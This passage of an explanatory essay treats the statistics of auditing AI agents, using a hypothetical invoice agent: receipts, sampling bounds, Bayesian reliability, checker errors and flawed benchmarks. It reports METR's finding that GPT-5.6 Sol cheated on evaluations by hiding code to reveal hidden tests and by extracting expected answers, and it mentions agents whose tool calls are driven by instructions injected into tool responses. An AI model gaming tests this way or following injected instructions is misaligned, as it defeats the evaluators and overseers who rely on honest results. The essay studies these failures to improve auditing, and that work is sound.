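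Calls that change something are harder still to check. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice-creation request that times out. The agent's record shows that the request went out, but not whether the invoice exists. Repeating the request could create a second invoice. Looking for the invoice first is safer but not conclusive, because the original request may still be in progress. Some services prevent duplicates by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring repeats, but only until the key expires.

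A replay repeats any fault built into the tool, so the auditor also needs a second source for comparison, such as the original invoices and bank statements.

### A perfect record of a wrong query

The main objection to this view is that a wrong query leads to a wrong answer even when it is recorded perfectly. If the agent enters Brandt Logistics's number when it should have entered another company's, the harness still runs the query correctly, signs the receipt and confirms that the answer matches the receipt. A zero-knowledge proof would likewise verify that the agent retrieved Brandt's balance, but it wouldn't detect that Brandt was the wrong company.

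A signed tool call can still be the result of manipulation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a signing scheme in which a call gets a valid signature even if the agent made it because of malicious instructions hidden in a tool's response. A separate list of permissions can block some of these calls, but it can't block a permitted call made for a harmful purpose.

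A record can be valid even when the evidence does not support the claim. Hu and colleagues damaged 16 valid records in nine ways, and their software rejected all 144 damaged versions. They then tested 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their sources to satisfy a simple overlap rule, and the software accepted all of them. A stricter rule, tested separately on 384 pairs of claims and sources, had a false-acceptance rate of 7%.

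The benefit of receipts therefore depends on which errors the agent makes. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, 120 because the agent invented a tool result and 80 because it used a wrong input. If receipts catch 94.2% of the inventions, about 87 wrong answers remain. If only 20 of the 200 are inventions, about 181 remain. Gurram's tests suggest the benefit could be large for some combinations of model and harness and close to zero for others.

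Defenders of recording reply that auditors can still sample, and that the record makes each audit faster. The clerk no longer has to work out which tool and inputs the agent used, and can compare them directly with the question. If this takes two minutes instead of ten, 299 audits take about ten hours instead of 50. The number of audits needed for a 1% bound stays the same, and the shorter check covers only the choice of tool and inputs.

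The saving requires a record that people can read, so the company has to keep the actual inputs and outputs. A hash can show that somebody changed the supplier number, but the clerk can't read the number from it. *Chronicle* (2026) warns that such recordings may contain secrets or personal data, so the company would have to protect this second copy of its supplier data.

Defenders also argue that the record gives auditors a complete sampling frame. Once the auditor has the top hash of the Merkle tree, the operator can't remove a receipt undetected before the sample is drawn. But an answer that the agent made up without calling a tool has no receipt, so a sample of receipts can't include it. The auditor should instead sample from a list of all answers, each linked to its receipts or marked as having none. Calls that bypass the harness are also missing from the record, a problem Basu acknowledges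 for autonomous web agents, whose internal calls the harness may not control.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is developing "evaluation probes", automated checks built into an agent's workflow to test whether the recorded evidence supports the agent's claims. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes a test system that answers a research question from a collection of trusted documents and writes a report with citations. A language model then uses written criteria to check, for every citation, whether the source supports the claim, whether the report conveys the source's full message and whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim.

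The probes save each verdict and the reasons for it in a machine-readable audit trail. For the invoice agent, a similar probe could compare the clerk's question with the supplier named on the invoices and flag that the invoices belong to Brandt Logistics. In May 2026 the project was still at an early stage, and NIST was asking engineers and compliance officers for advice. A language model gives the verdicts, so some will be wrong, and recording them more securely won't make them more accurate.

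## The case that clean audits say little about rare errors

Three hundred clean audits can support the claim that the invoice agent's error rate is below 1%. That may be good enough for questions about balances, but not for payments that nobody can reverse. Sceptics argue that the worst errors are often so rare that no affordable number of checks would find them. An agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing 300 audits without an error, and one with a rate of one in a million has a 99.97% chance, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart.

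### Why testing runs out

Engineers made this argument about ordinary software in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered computers that control things like aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement was that the chance of failure in ten hours of operation should be at most one in a billion. A system that only just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing, which is more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

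The formula for clean audits leads to similar trouble with the invoice agent. These are the numbers needed for 95% confidence:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits if d = 1 | Clean audits if d = 0.5 | Clerk's time if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 600 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 60,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 6 million | 500,000 hours |

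The last row would keep one clerk busy for nearly 300 years. The agent also takes 25 years to produce three million answers, so hiring more clerks wouldn't help much. (The error rate here is the agent's tendency to make errors on questions of this kind. In a single month of 10,000 answers, even one error is a rate of one in 10,000.)

Fixing the errors that audits find tends to leave the rare ones in place, because frequent errors tend to turn up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Nearly twelve times as much testing brought less than a fourfold increase in the estimated time between failures. The paper also cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in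 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement falls from over a million years to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not all.

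This exception could matter for AI audits. A program that checked an answer in a tenth of a second would get through three million in about 83 hours, given enough realistic questions. But the auditor would have to trust all three million of the program's verdicts. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about whether the tests can be trusted now matter more. They also deny ever having claimed a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

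### What a prior belief adds

Auditors usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses such beliefs as probabilities, and a posterior is the prior updated with the evidence.

Without useful prior knowledge, a clean record supports only modest predictions. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts from a simple form of ignorance and sees a system run for some time without failure should give it an even chance of running without failure for the same length of time again. By the same rule, an agent that has passed all 300 of its audits has a 300/(300 + 10,000), or 2.9%, chance of getting the next 10,000 answers all right.

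Strong prior beliefs improve the prediction, but the prediction then comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million more. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance of lasting that long at 46% before the test.

The conclusion also depends on what higher error rate seems possible. Suppose two accountants each think there is a 50% chance that the agent's error rate is one in a million. If it isn't, the first thinks it is 1% and the second thinks it is one in 10,000. After 300 clean audits, the first should be 95% sure of the one-in-a-million rate, and the second only 51% sure.

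Conservative Bayesian inference is used when an assessor can justify only part of a prior. The assessor might have good grounds for being 90% sure that the error rate is at or below some target, but no grounds for being more specific. The method considers every prior that is consistent with this belief and reports the least favourable posterior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a formula for this. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the error rate is at most a target ε. After n clean tests, the confidence that it is at most a less strict bound p is at least

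θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The second accountant learned so little because the least favourable prior puts all the doubt on error rates just above p, which tests have the most trouble detecting.

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to self-driving cars, asking how many miles without a death would show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The last column applies the formula to the invoice agent, with flawless checks and a target 100 times stricter than the bound, as in the car example.

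| Prior belief | Miles without a death | Clean audits for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None (classical statistics) | 275 million | 3 million |
| 90% sure of meeting the target | 69 million | 755,000 |
| 10% sure of meeting the target | 476 million | 5.2 million |

The 95% confidence level means something different in the first row than in the other two. In the classical row, it means that an unsafe car has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, while in the others it means that a car with a clean record has a 95% probability of being safe.

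A well-founded prior can therefore cut the number of tests required by three quarters. But no number of clean tests supports a bound stricter than ε, because the assessor has not justified any belief about rates below ε. The method also requires much more testing after failures. With 43 deaths on record, Zhao and colleagues need 79 billion miles to support a claim that would require 5 billion under classical statistics.

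An assessor who can justify only part of a prior may need to see many more requests handled without failure to reach the same confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many requests software must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% confident that it will handle the next 46. If the assessor treats every possible failure rate as equally likely (a uniform prior), the software must handle 4,602 requests. If the assessor commits to that prior at only two points, the number can rise to 46,861.

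A small chance that a system is unsafe can also account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have one on one flight in 100. A passenger on a new model then has about a one in 1,000 chance of an accident, and nearly all of that risk comes from the 10%.

Safe flights reduce this risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the mathematics for conservative claims of this kind in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its agent's error rate is at most one in a million. After 300 clean audits, the worst-case chance that the next answer is wrong is about one in 7,600. That is far lower than the 1% bound, but still about 130 times the one-in-a-million rate.

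### When the count has to start again

These numbers all hold only if the agent's error rate stays the same. If the company replaces the model every six months and audits 300 answers a month, it never has more than 1,800 audits of one version. Even if all of them are clean, the bound can't get below about 0.17%, however long the company keeps auditing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse the system becomes.

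The mix of tasks can also change. The agent that got every foreign-currency credit note wrong had an error rate of 0.5% only because such questions were 0.5% of its work. If the company buys a Swiss subsidiary and that share rises to 10%, the error rate also rises to 10%, although neither the agent nor its tools have changed. An auditor who recorded results by type of question could calculate the new rate from the old audits, but a sample of 300 would contain only one or two of these credit notes. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates separate failure rates for different driving situations, but still calls it impractical to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes by mileage alone.

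The company can sometimes still use its old audits. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim for that version. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original 69 million because the assessors had strong grounds for trusting the old version but know only that the new one is probably no worse.

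Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their one numerical example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. They leave changes to the car's software for future work, so the example is more relevant to a new mix of questions than to a new model.

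Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a company fixes an error, keeping the failure on record and assuming that the fix changed nothing can be more cautious than resetting the count to zero. With the uniform prior, software that has failed once needs 9,229 requests in total. Even if it failed on the last of the planned 4,602, 4,627 would remain, slightly more than the 4,602 needed after a restart. With the partly defended prior, restarting can be the more cautious choice by their figures. The total after one failure is 52,320, so a failure at request 40,000 leaves 12,320 to go, compared with 46,861 after a restart.

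### The same error rate with different stakes

An error rate counts every error equally, whatever it costs. Suppose the agent answers 10,000 balance questions a month, and each wrong answer costs €40 to sort out. It also makes one €4 million payment a month, which the company can't recover if it goes to the wrong account. Both tasks have an error rate of 0.1%.

The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. For the balances, it is 10,000 × 0.001 × €40 = €400 a month. For the single payment, it is 0.001 × €4 million = €4,000 a month, ten times as much.

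The company will see about ten wrong balances a month, so it can budget for them and look for their causes. In almost 99% of years it will see no wrong payment, and then one year it may lose €4 million. If that would bankrupt the company, even the expected loss understates the problem, because no later savings can make up for it. In the month when the wrong payment occurs, a random sample of 300 outputs has only a 3% chance of including it.

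### What deterrence can do

Some audits work without finding many errors, because the threat of being caught changes how people behave. Suppose an AI provider saves one cent each time it secretly uses a smaller model. If an auditor examines one response in 100,000, the check detects half of the substitutions it examines, and the penalty is €10,000, then each substitution costs the provider an average of five cents in penalties, so cheating loses money. Guo and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they assume that a dishonest server will cheat often.

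An honest mistake involves no such calculation. The agent gains nothing by confusing Brandt Metals with Brandt Logistics, and it would confuse them just as often if the penalty were €10 million. A larger penalty might persuade the developer to test more thoroughly, but the developer would still face the original problem of finding the error.

Deterrence is also weak against someone who needs to cheat only once. If an employee could use the agent to divert the €4 million payment, and an audit had a 3% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed €133 million to make the attempt unprofitable on average.

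### Putting the audits where errors cost most

Defenders of audits can reply that auditors may sample some outputs at a higher rate than others. Suppose the agent makes 100 payments a month alongside the 10,000 answers. A simple random sample of 300 outputs would include about three payments. If the auditor instead checks all 100 payments and a random 200 of the answers, flawless checks will find every wrong payment, while the bound on the error rate among the answers rises only from 1% to 1.5%.

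That is a good trade, and it largely answers the sceptics when the company knows which outputs are dangerous. Checking only half of the payments would be much less reassuring, since a single wrong payment would have a 50% chance of being missed. The approach also fails when an ordinary-looking answer turns out to matter. For example, a wrong balance could cost far more than €40 if the finance director relied on it in a loan application.

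Financial auditors can set the rates automatically with monetary-unit sampling. They draw individual euros at random and check the payments those euros belong to. Suppose the 100 payments total €10 million, including the one of €4 million. Among 300 randomly drawn euros, at least one is practically certain to come from the largest payment, while a payment of €400 has about a 1% chance of selection. If all the checks are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the money, or €100,000, was paid wrongly. A 1% bound on the number of wrong payments would still allow one wrong payment, which could be the €4 million one.

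The sample still has a 22% chance of missing a wrong payment of €50,000. The method also works badly for amounts that are too low. If the agent reports that the company owes Brandt nothing, that answer contains no euros to draw, so the auditor would need another source, such as Brandt's own statements. Some errors have little to do with the amount, such as a €200 payment to a firm under sanctions.

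### Checking before the money leaves

An audit after a payment is made can show that €4 million went to the wrong account, but it can't recover the money. The company could instead have a clerk check every payment before it is sent to the bank. Checking 100 payments a month at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours.

This removes the risk that the sample leaves out the wrong payment, but the clerk can still overlook the error. If the agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong and the check catches 90% of those, one payment in 10,000 still goes wrong. The expected loss on the €4 million payment falls from €4,000 to €400 a month. Delaying payments for a day would let the company cancel any that a later check finds to be wrong.

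Adding more checks lowers the error rate less than expected if the checks tend to miss the same errors. Butler and Finelli examine the equivalent idea in software, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the majority result is used. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But they cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, testing can't establish how often versions fail together, because a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures even if they happened once in ten million hours. Clerks who check the same payment may also miss the same errors, so the company can't multiply their individual chances of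 missing one.

The company can also add safeguards so that it doesn't need an extremely reliable agent. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, which didn't allow plant designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to provide separate safety mechanisms. For the invoice agent, a simple program could block every payment to a bank account that the company hasn't already confirmed with the supplier.

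### Adding independent evidence

A blocking program like this can also provide the prior belief that audits alone can't. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for self-driving cars, this belief could come from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

Suppose the company's engineers can justify 90% confidence that, with the program in place, at most one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account. By the formula above, 830 clean audits would then give 95% confidence that at most one payment in 1,000 goes wrong. The classical method, which doesn't use the engineers' prior, needs 2,995. At 100 payments a month, the audits would take just over eight months with the prior and about two and a half years without it.

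Evidence from outside testing, such as a developer's past successes or formal proofs, is most useful for moderate claims like this one. Littlewood and Strigini examined several ways to combine such evidence with testing and concluded that the combination still falls far short of the most extreme requirements.

Another option is to limit the use of a new system at first and extend it as evidence of safe operation builds up, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification this way. Test flights can't show that a new type will be safe over the 100 million or more flights it may eventually make. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are in service, and those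 months then provide evidence for the next six.

The invoice agent could start with 100 small payments, then make 100 more, then 200, so that each stage is no longer than the clean record before it. If the company was 90% confident at the start that the agent and the blocking program together would never send money to the wrong account, a formula in Salako and Muhammad's paper gives at least a 97% chance that the next stage will also have no such errors. Without useful prior knowledge, the chance was 50%. A cap on payment size limits the loss if an error occurs.

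The 90% prior has to come from evidence other than the audits, and that evidence may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly safety assessments can fail. Nobody could defend such a prior for the agents in Gurram's study, since even the best of them often gave wrong answers. Engineers might defend one for a short program that compares account numbers with a confirmed list, but only for the errors that the program can block.

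## Whether the check itself can be relied on

Most of the calculations so far assume that the checker works properly. But a clerk may compare Brandt's balance with the wrong supplier's file, and a checking program may have a bug. A few extra checks can make up for occasional mistakes, but adding more can't make up for a fault that affects them all.

### What a careless checker costs

A wrong answer has the best chance of passing a check if the checker works correctly with probability only c and every botched check passes. That chance is then at most

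(1 − c) + cq = 1 − c(1 − q) = 1 − d.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer reaches this limit if correct checks miss the error with probability exactly q. A clerk who sometimes approves files without opening them comes close to this worst case. A clerk who opens the wrong supplier's file will probably find that nothing matches and reject the answer. She therefore catches more wrong answers than the formula guarantees, but she also rejects right ones.

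For Freivalds' check of a matrix product, q is 1/2. For a random draw from the schedule's 100 requirements, it is 0.99.

| Execution reliability, c | Highest chance that a wrong matrix product passes one check | Matrix checks needed for δ = 5% | Schedule checks needed for δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 299 |
| 0.9 | 55% | 6 | 332 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 11 | 598 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 59 | 2,995 |

A checker who gets one check in ten wrong therefore needs only one more matrix check, or 33 more schedule checks. For the schedule, reading the whole list of requirements still takes fewer checks. If the schedule breaks one requirement and c is 0.9, one full reading misses it with probability at most 10%. Two full readings take 200 checks and reduce that to 1%.

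### A reliability that holds for every response

These figures are valid only if c holds for every response the AI system could give, whatever happened earlier in the review, including mistakes that nobody noticed. An average success rate can't establish this, because the system may start to present its answers in a form that is harder to check. A developer could cause this change by accident by keeping whichever format clerks reject least often.

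A clerk's reliability can also change during a review, as she gets tired or starts to trust an agent that has passed several checks. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether people can carry out the checks they propose.

It's easier to justify a value of c if the check leaves little to the clerk's judgement. The company could require the agent to list invoice numbers and amounts in a fixed format, and have a program compare them with the database. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' protocol rejects any message that breaks a preset format or length limit, and in the matrix example a program does the arithmetic. A program doesn't get tired and isn't swayed by presentation, but a bug in it may affect every check.

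### A fault that affects every check

Suppose there is a probability ε that the checking program is broken throughout the review and passes everything. For example, it might load an empty table from the database and find no mismatches. Otherwise it works, and each check exposes a wrong answer with probability at least d. The chance that a wrong answer passes all n checks can then be as high as

ε + (1 − ε)(1 − d)ⁿ.

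The second part shrinks with every additional check, but the first part stays the same. With ε = 0.02 and d = 1/2, as for a matrix product, the results are:

| Checks | Limit on false acceptance if the program works | Limit with a 2% chance that it is broken | Chance that it is broken, if a wrong answer has passed every check at these limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.1% | 40% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 57% |
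| 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 2.0% | over 99.99% |

A company with a 5% target needs six checks instead of five. If its target is 1%, no number of checks is enough.

The last column shows why c has to hold after every history. Before the review, the program has a 98% chance of performing any given check correctly. Using c = 0.98 in the formula for separate mistakes gives a false-acceptance limit of 0.12% after ten checks, which is too low by a factor of almost 18. If a wrong answer has passed ten checks, the program is almost certainly broken, so the chance that it performs the next check correctly has fallen to about 5%.

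The same fault weakens audits that bound an error rate. If the checking program works, an agent that gets 1% of answers wrong has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 audits. If there is a 2% chance that the program is broken and passes every answer, the agent's chance rises to 6.8%, and the auditor needs 347 audits to bring it back below 5%.

Faults like this do occur. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, describe software for testing agents on tasks in which information changes partway through, such as when an appointment moves to another clinic. They found 11 defects in their own system during development, seven of them in code that had already been used to score a model's run.

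One precaution is not to count a check as a pass when it can't run. When EnvOS examines a new task and can't complete one of its checks, it reports an error and keeps the task out of the evaluation. This would deal with the empty table if the program treats an empty table as an error.

A second checker can also help if it has different weaknesses. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, compared two ways of identifying reliable answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPQA Diamond science questions. One was to ask for eight answers to each question and see whether they agreed. All eight agreed on 142 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 12 of them. The other was to have Claude Haiku 4.5 question Sonnet about its answer. This method rejected eight of the 12 wrong answers, but also 27 of the 130 right ones.

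Agreement is much weaker evidence when the checkers all lack the same information, as Gurram's three annotators did.

### When a right answer fails

A right answer has to pass every check, so adding checks makes it more likely that a checker's mistake will cause a false alarm. If c, the chance of doing a check correctly, is 0.9, a correct matrix product is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of passing six checks. If c is 0.5, the guaranteed chance of passing 11 checks is about 0.05%. These are worst cases because they assume that every botched check rejects a right answer, whereas a clerk who approves files without opening them never raises a false alarm.

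A review can therefore use too many checks as well as too few. Suppose the company wants to accept at most 5% of wrong matrix products and at least 90% of right ones. If c is 0.99, it can use between five and ten checks. Four would let too many wrong products through, and 11 could reject too many right ones. If c is 0.9, no number of checks meets both targets, because the company needs at least six to catch enough wrong products, but more than one would reject too many right ones. Meeting both targets requires c to be at least about 0.98.

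The company could reduce false alarms by having a second clerk repeat each failed check with the same random choices, and rejecting the product only if both clerks fail it. Suppose each clerk works correctly nine times in ten, whatever the other has done. Each check then rejects a wrong product with probability at least 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5%, so six checks still keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 5%. A right product fails a check only if both clerks make a mistake, which happens at most 1% of the time, so its minimum chance of passing all six checks rises from 53% to 94%.

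The AI system can also cause false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the matrix check, the agent must supply intermediate sums, and an error in one of them causes the check to reject a correct product. They assume an honest agent supplies adequate sums 99% of the time. Under that assumption, and with the effort available for the review, exactly five checks meet both of the company's targets.

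### Five small checks or one full check

Multiplying the matrices again is an exact check, so q = 0. But a person might make a mistake in the long calculation, and the false-acceptance limit is then 1 − c. Zhang and colleagues ask whether running Freivalds' check five times would be safer for matrices with 20 rows, given the same total effort.

The paper assumes that a check becomes less reliable as its "cognitive load" rises, meaning how much a person has to read and keep in mind. It assigns a load of 0.20 to the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 to each small check.

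| Review | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Guaranteed chance of accepting a right product | Meets the 5% and 90% targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small checks | 0.033 | 0.911 | Yes |
| One full check, load 0.20 | 0.062 | 0.938 | No |
| One full check, load 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.966 | Yes |

With the original load, only the five small checks meet both targets. When its load is halved, the full check meets both targets. It then does almost as well against wrong products and better with right ones.

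The loads are illustrative and don't come from experiments with people. The model also favours the small checks by assuming that each is as reliable with a fifth of the effort as with all of it, because extra effort has stopped helping by that point. The example shows that splitting up a check can help, but a company would have to time and test its own clerks to find out whether it does.

### Correcting an error rate for the checker's mistakes

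An auditor can tolerate false alarms when estimating an error rate, as long as she knows how common they are. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers and flags 50 of them, or 5%, as wrong. The company has found from tests with known answers that the clerk flags 80% of wrong answers (her sensitivity) and passes 97% of right ones (her specificity).

If the true error rate is p, the share of answers she flags is

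r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here it gives 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%, so about 26 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The clerk catches 21 of them but also flags 29 correct answers, so most of her flags are false alarms.

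The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If her specificity is 95% instead of 97%, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 50 flags. If it is 99%, the estimate is about 5.1%.

Telling these cases apart requires many answers whose correctness is already known. If the clerk flags six of 200 answers known to be right, her measured specificity is 97%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 94% to 99%. The error rate could then be as low as zero or as high as 5%, even before allowing for chance in the sample of 1,000.

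A cheaper solution is to have a senior accountant rework the 50 flagged answers. If she confirms that 21 are wrong, the company can divide 21 by the clerk's sensitivity of 0.8 to get the same estimate of about 26 wrong answers. The company doesn't need to know the clerk's specificity for this, but it still needs to know what share of errors the clerk misses.

The correction uses sensitivity, the average chance of catching the errors this agent actually makes, while the detection rate d has to hold for every possible error. A clerk who always misses foreign-currency mistakes might have a sensitivity of 80% and a d of zero. The 80% would help to estimate the agent's error rate, but it wouldn't justify accepting a particular credit note.

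### Language models as checkers

When a language model does the checking, nobody can derive c or q from the structure of the task. Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't apply here, because models can miss flaws and raise bad objections. They therefore measure how often the accepted answers are right.

In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4-mini questioned GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only two of 45 wrong initial answers unchanged, but it also accepted just 83 of 153 right ones unchanged. Users of this system would rarely get a wrong answer, but they would lose nearly half of the right ones.

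On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Of the answers it accepted from Sonnet, 15% were right, compared with 22% of the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted claims it couldn't evaluate. If that is correct, an answer that passed its review was slightly less likely to be right than one that didn't.

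A checker that works well overall can still fail in one subject. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, 59% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 31% of the others. In mathematics, the figures were 77% and 28%. In engineering, the accepted answers were right less often than the others, at 31% compared with 56%. This may be chance, since there were only 25 engineering questions, but a company that relied on the overall figure would miss a real reversal.

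The reliability of a check also depends on its instructions. When Sonnet answered a question and checked its answer in a single response, it always accepted the answer unless the instructions required at least one challenge. With that requirement, acceptance became informative about whether the answer was right, but accepted answers were right less often than those that passed other checks, such as agreement across eight samples.

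### Test suites as checkers

A computer runs a program's tests the same way each time, so c can be close to 1. But q is 1 for any mistake the tests don't cover, and the tests reject right answers if they require something the task didn't.

Flaws in a check are hard to avoid, even with expert review. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding ability, contains 500 problems from real software projects and uses hidden tests to decide whether a model has solved each one. Three experts reviewed every problem before it entered the set, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they failed working solutions that used another name.

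The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share of flawed problems in the whole set would be about 16%. This selection also made the audit more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. A lenient test lets wrong solutions pass, so the problem looks solved and is less likely to be audited.

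OpenAI also found that the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes to guess what the hidden tests required. A model can therefore pass because it remembers the problem, even if the tests run perfectly.

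In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation after the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, called 200 of these broken, while human engineers called 249 broken. The engineers reviewed only those 286 tasks, so they couldn't find faults in the other 445.

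This audit found that some tests rejected good solutions, while others checked too little and let incomplete ones pass. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers considered 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482, so at least 105 of those passes were on tasks they considered broken. Some of those solutions may still have been good.

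### When the scoring rule decides the result

An AI system may also attack the check. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran it on a set of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

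METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs with detected cheating. METR published one estimate that counts these runs as failures and another that counts them as successes. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) also reports an estimate that leaves them out.

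| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is partly why the middle interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities. Each also depends on how much cheating METR caught, because any it missed would have counted as success under every rule. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

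An auditor of the invoice agent could face a similar choice if the agent never queries the database, reports that the company owes a supplier nothing, and happens to be right. The answer counts as right if she checks only whether the figure matches the database, but as wrong if she also requires a real query. She should choose the rule before looking at the sample, because otherwise she could choose the one that gives the result she prefers.

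### Measuring a checker with planted errors

A company can test its clerk by secretly altering some answers and counting how many she catches. To measure c separately from q, it should plant errors that a correct check would always expose. For example, it could change the amount on one invoice and make sure she checks that invoice. If she misses the error, she did the check incorrectly, because the random draw could not have skipped that invoice.

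By the usual formula, if a reviewer catches all 59 randomly planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that she would catch at least 95% of errors planted in the same way. If she catches 90 of 100, that lower bound is about 84%. Both figures are averages over the errors the company planted. They may also slightly overstate her reliability, since she might reject an altered answer for the wrong reason.

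Planted errors are especially useful for detecting a fault that affects every check. A program that passes everything would miss the first planted error. Catching that error shows that the program doesn't pass everything, though it may still miss other kinds of error. The company should also include some unaltered answers that it knows are right, so that the test measures false alarms too.

Kadu and colleagues used this method on the software that grades agents in EnvOS. They took records of completed runs and corrupted them, for example by changing a time so that an update appeared to happen before the agent saw the old information. The grading software should refuse to count such a run. Separate AI systems designed two of the sets of corrupted records:

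| Designer of the errors | Corrupted records caught | Corrupted records counted as clean | Valid records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
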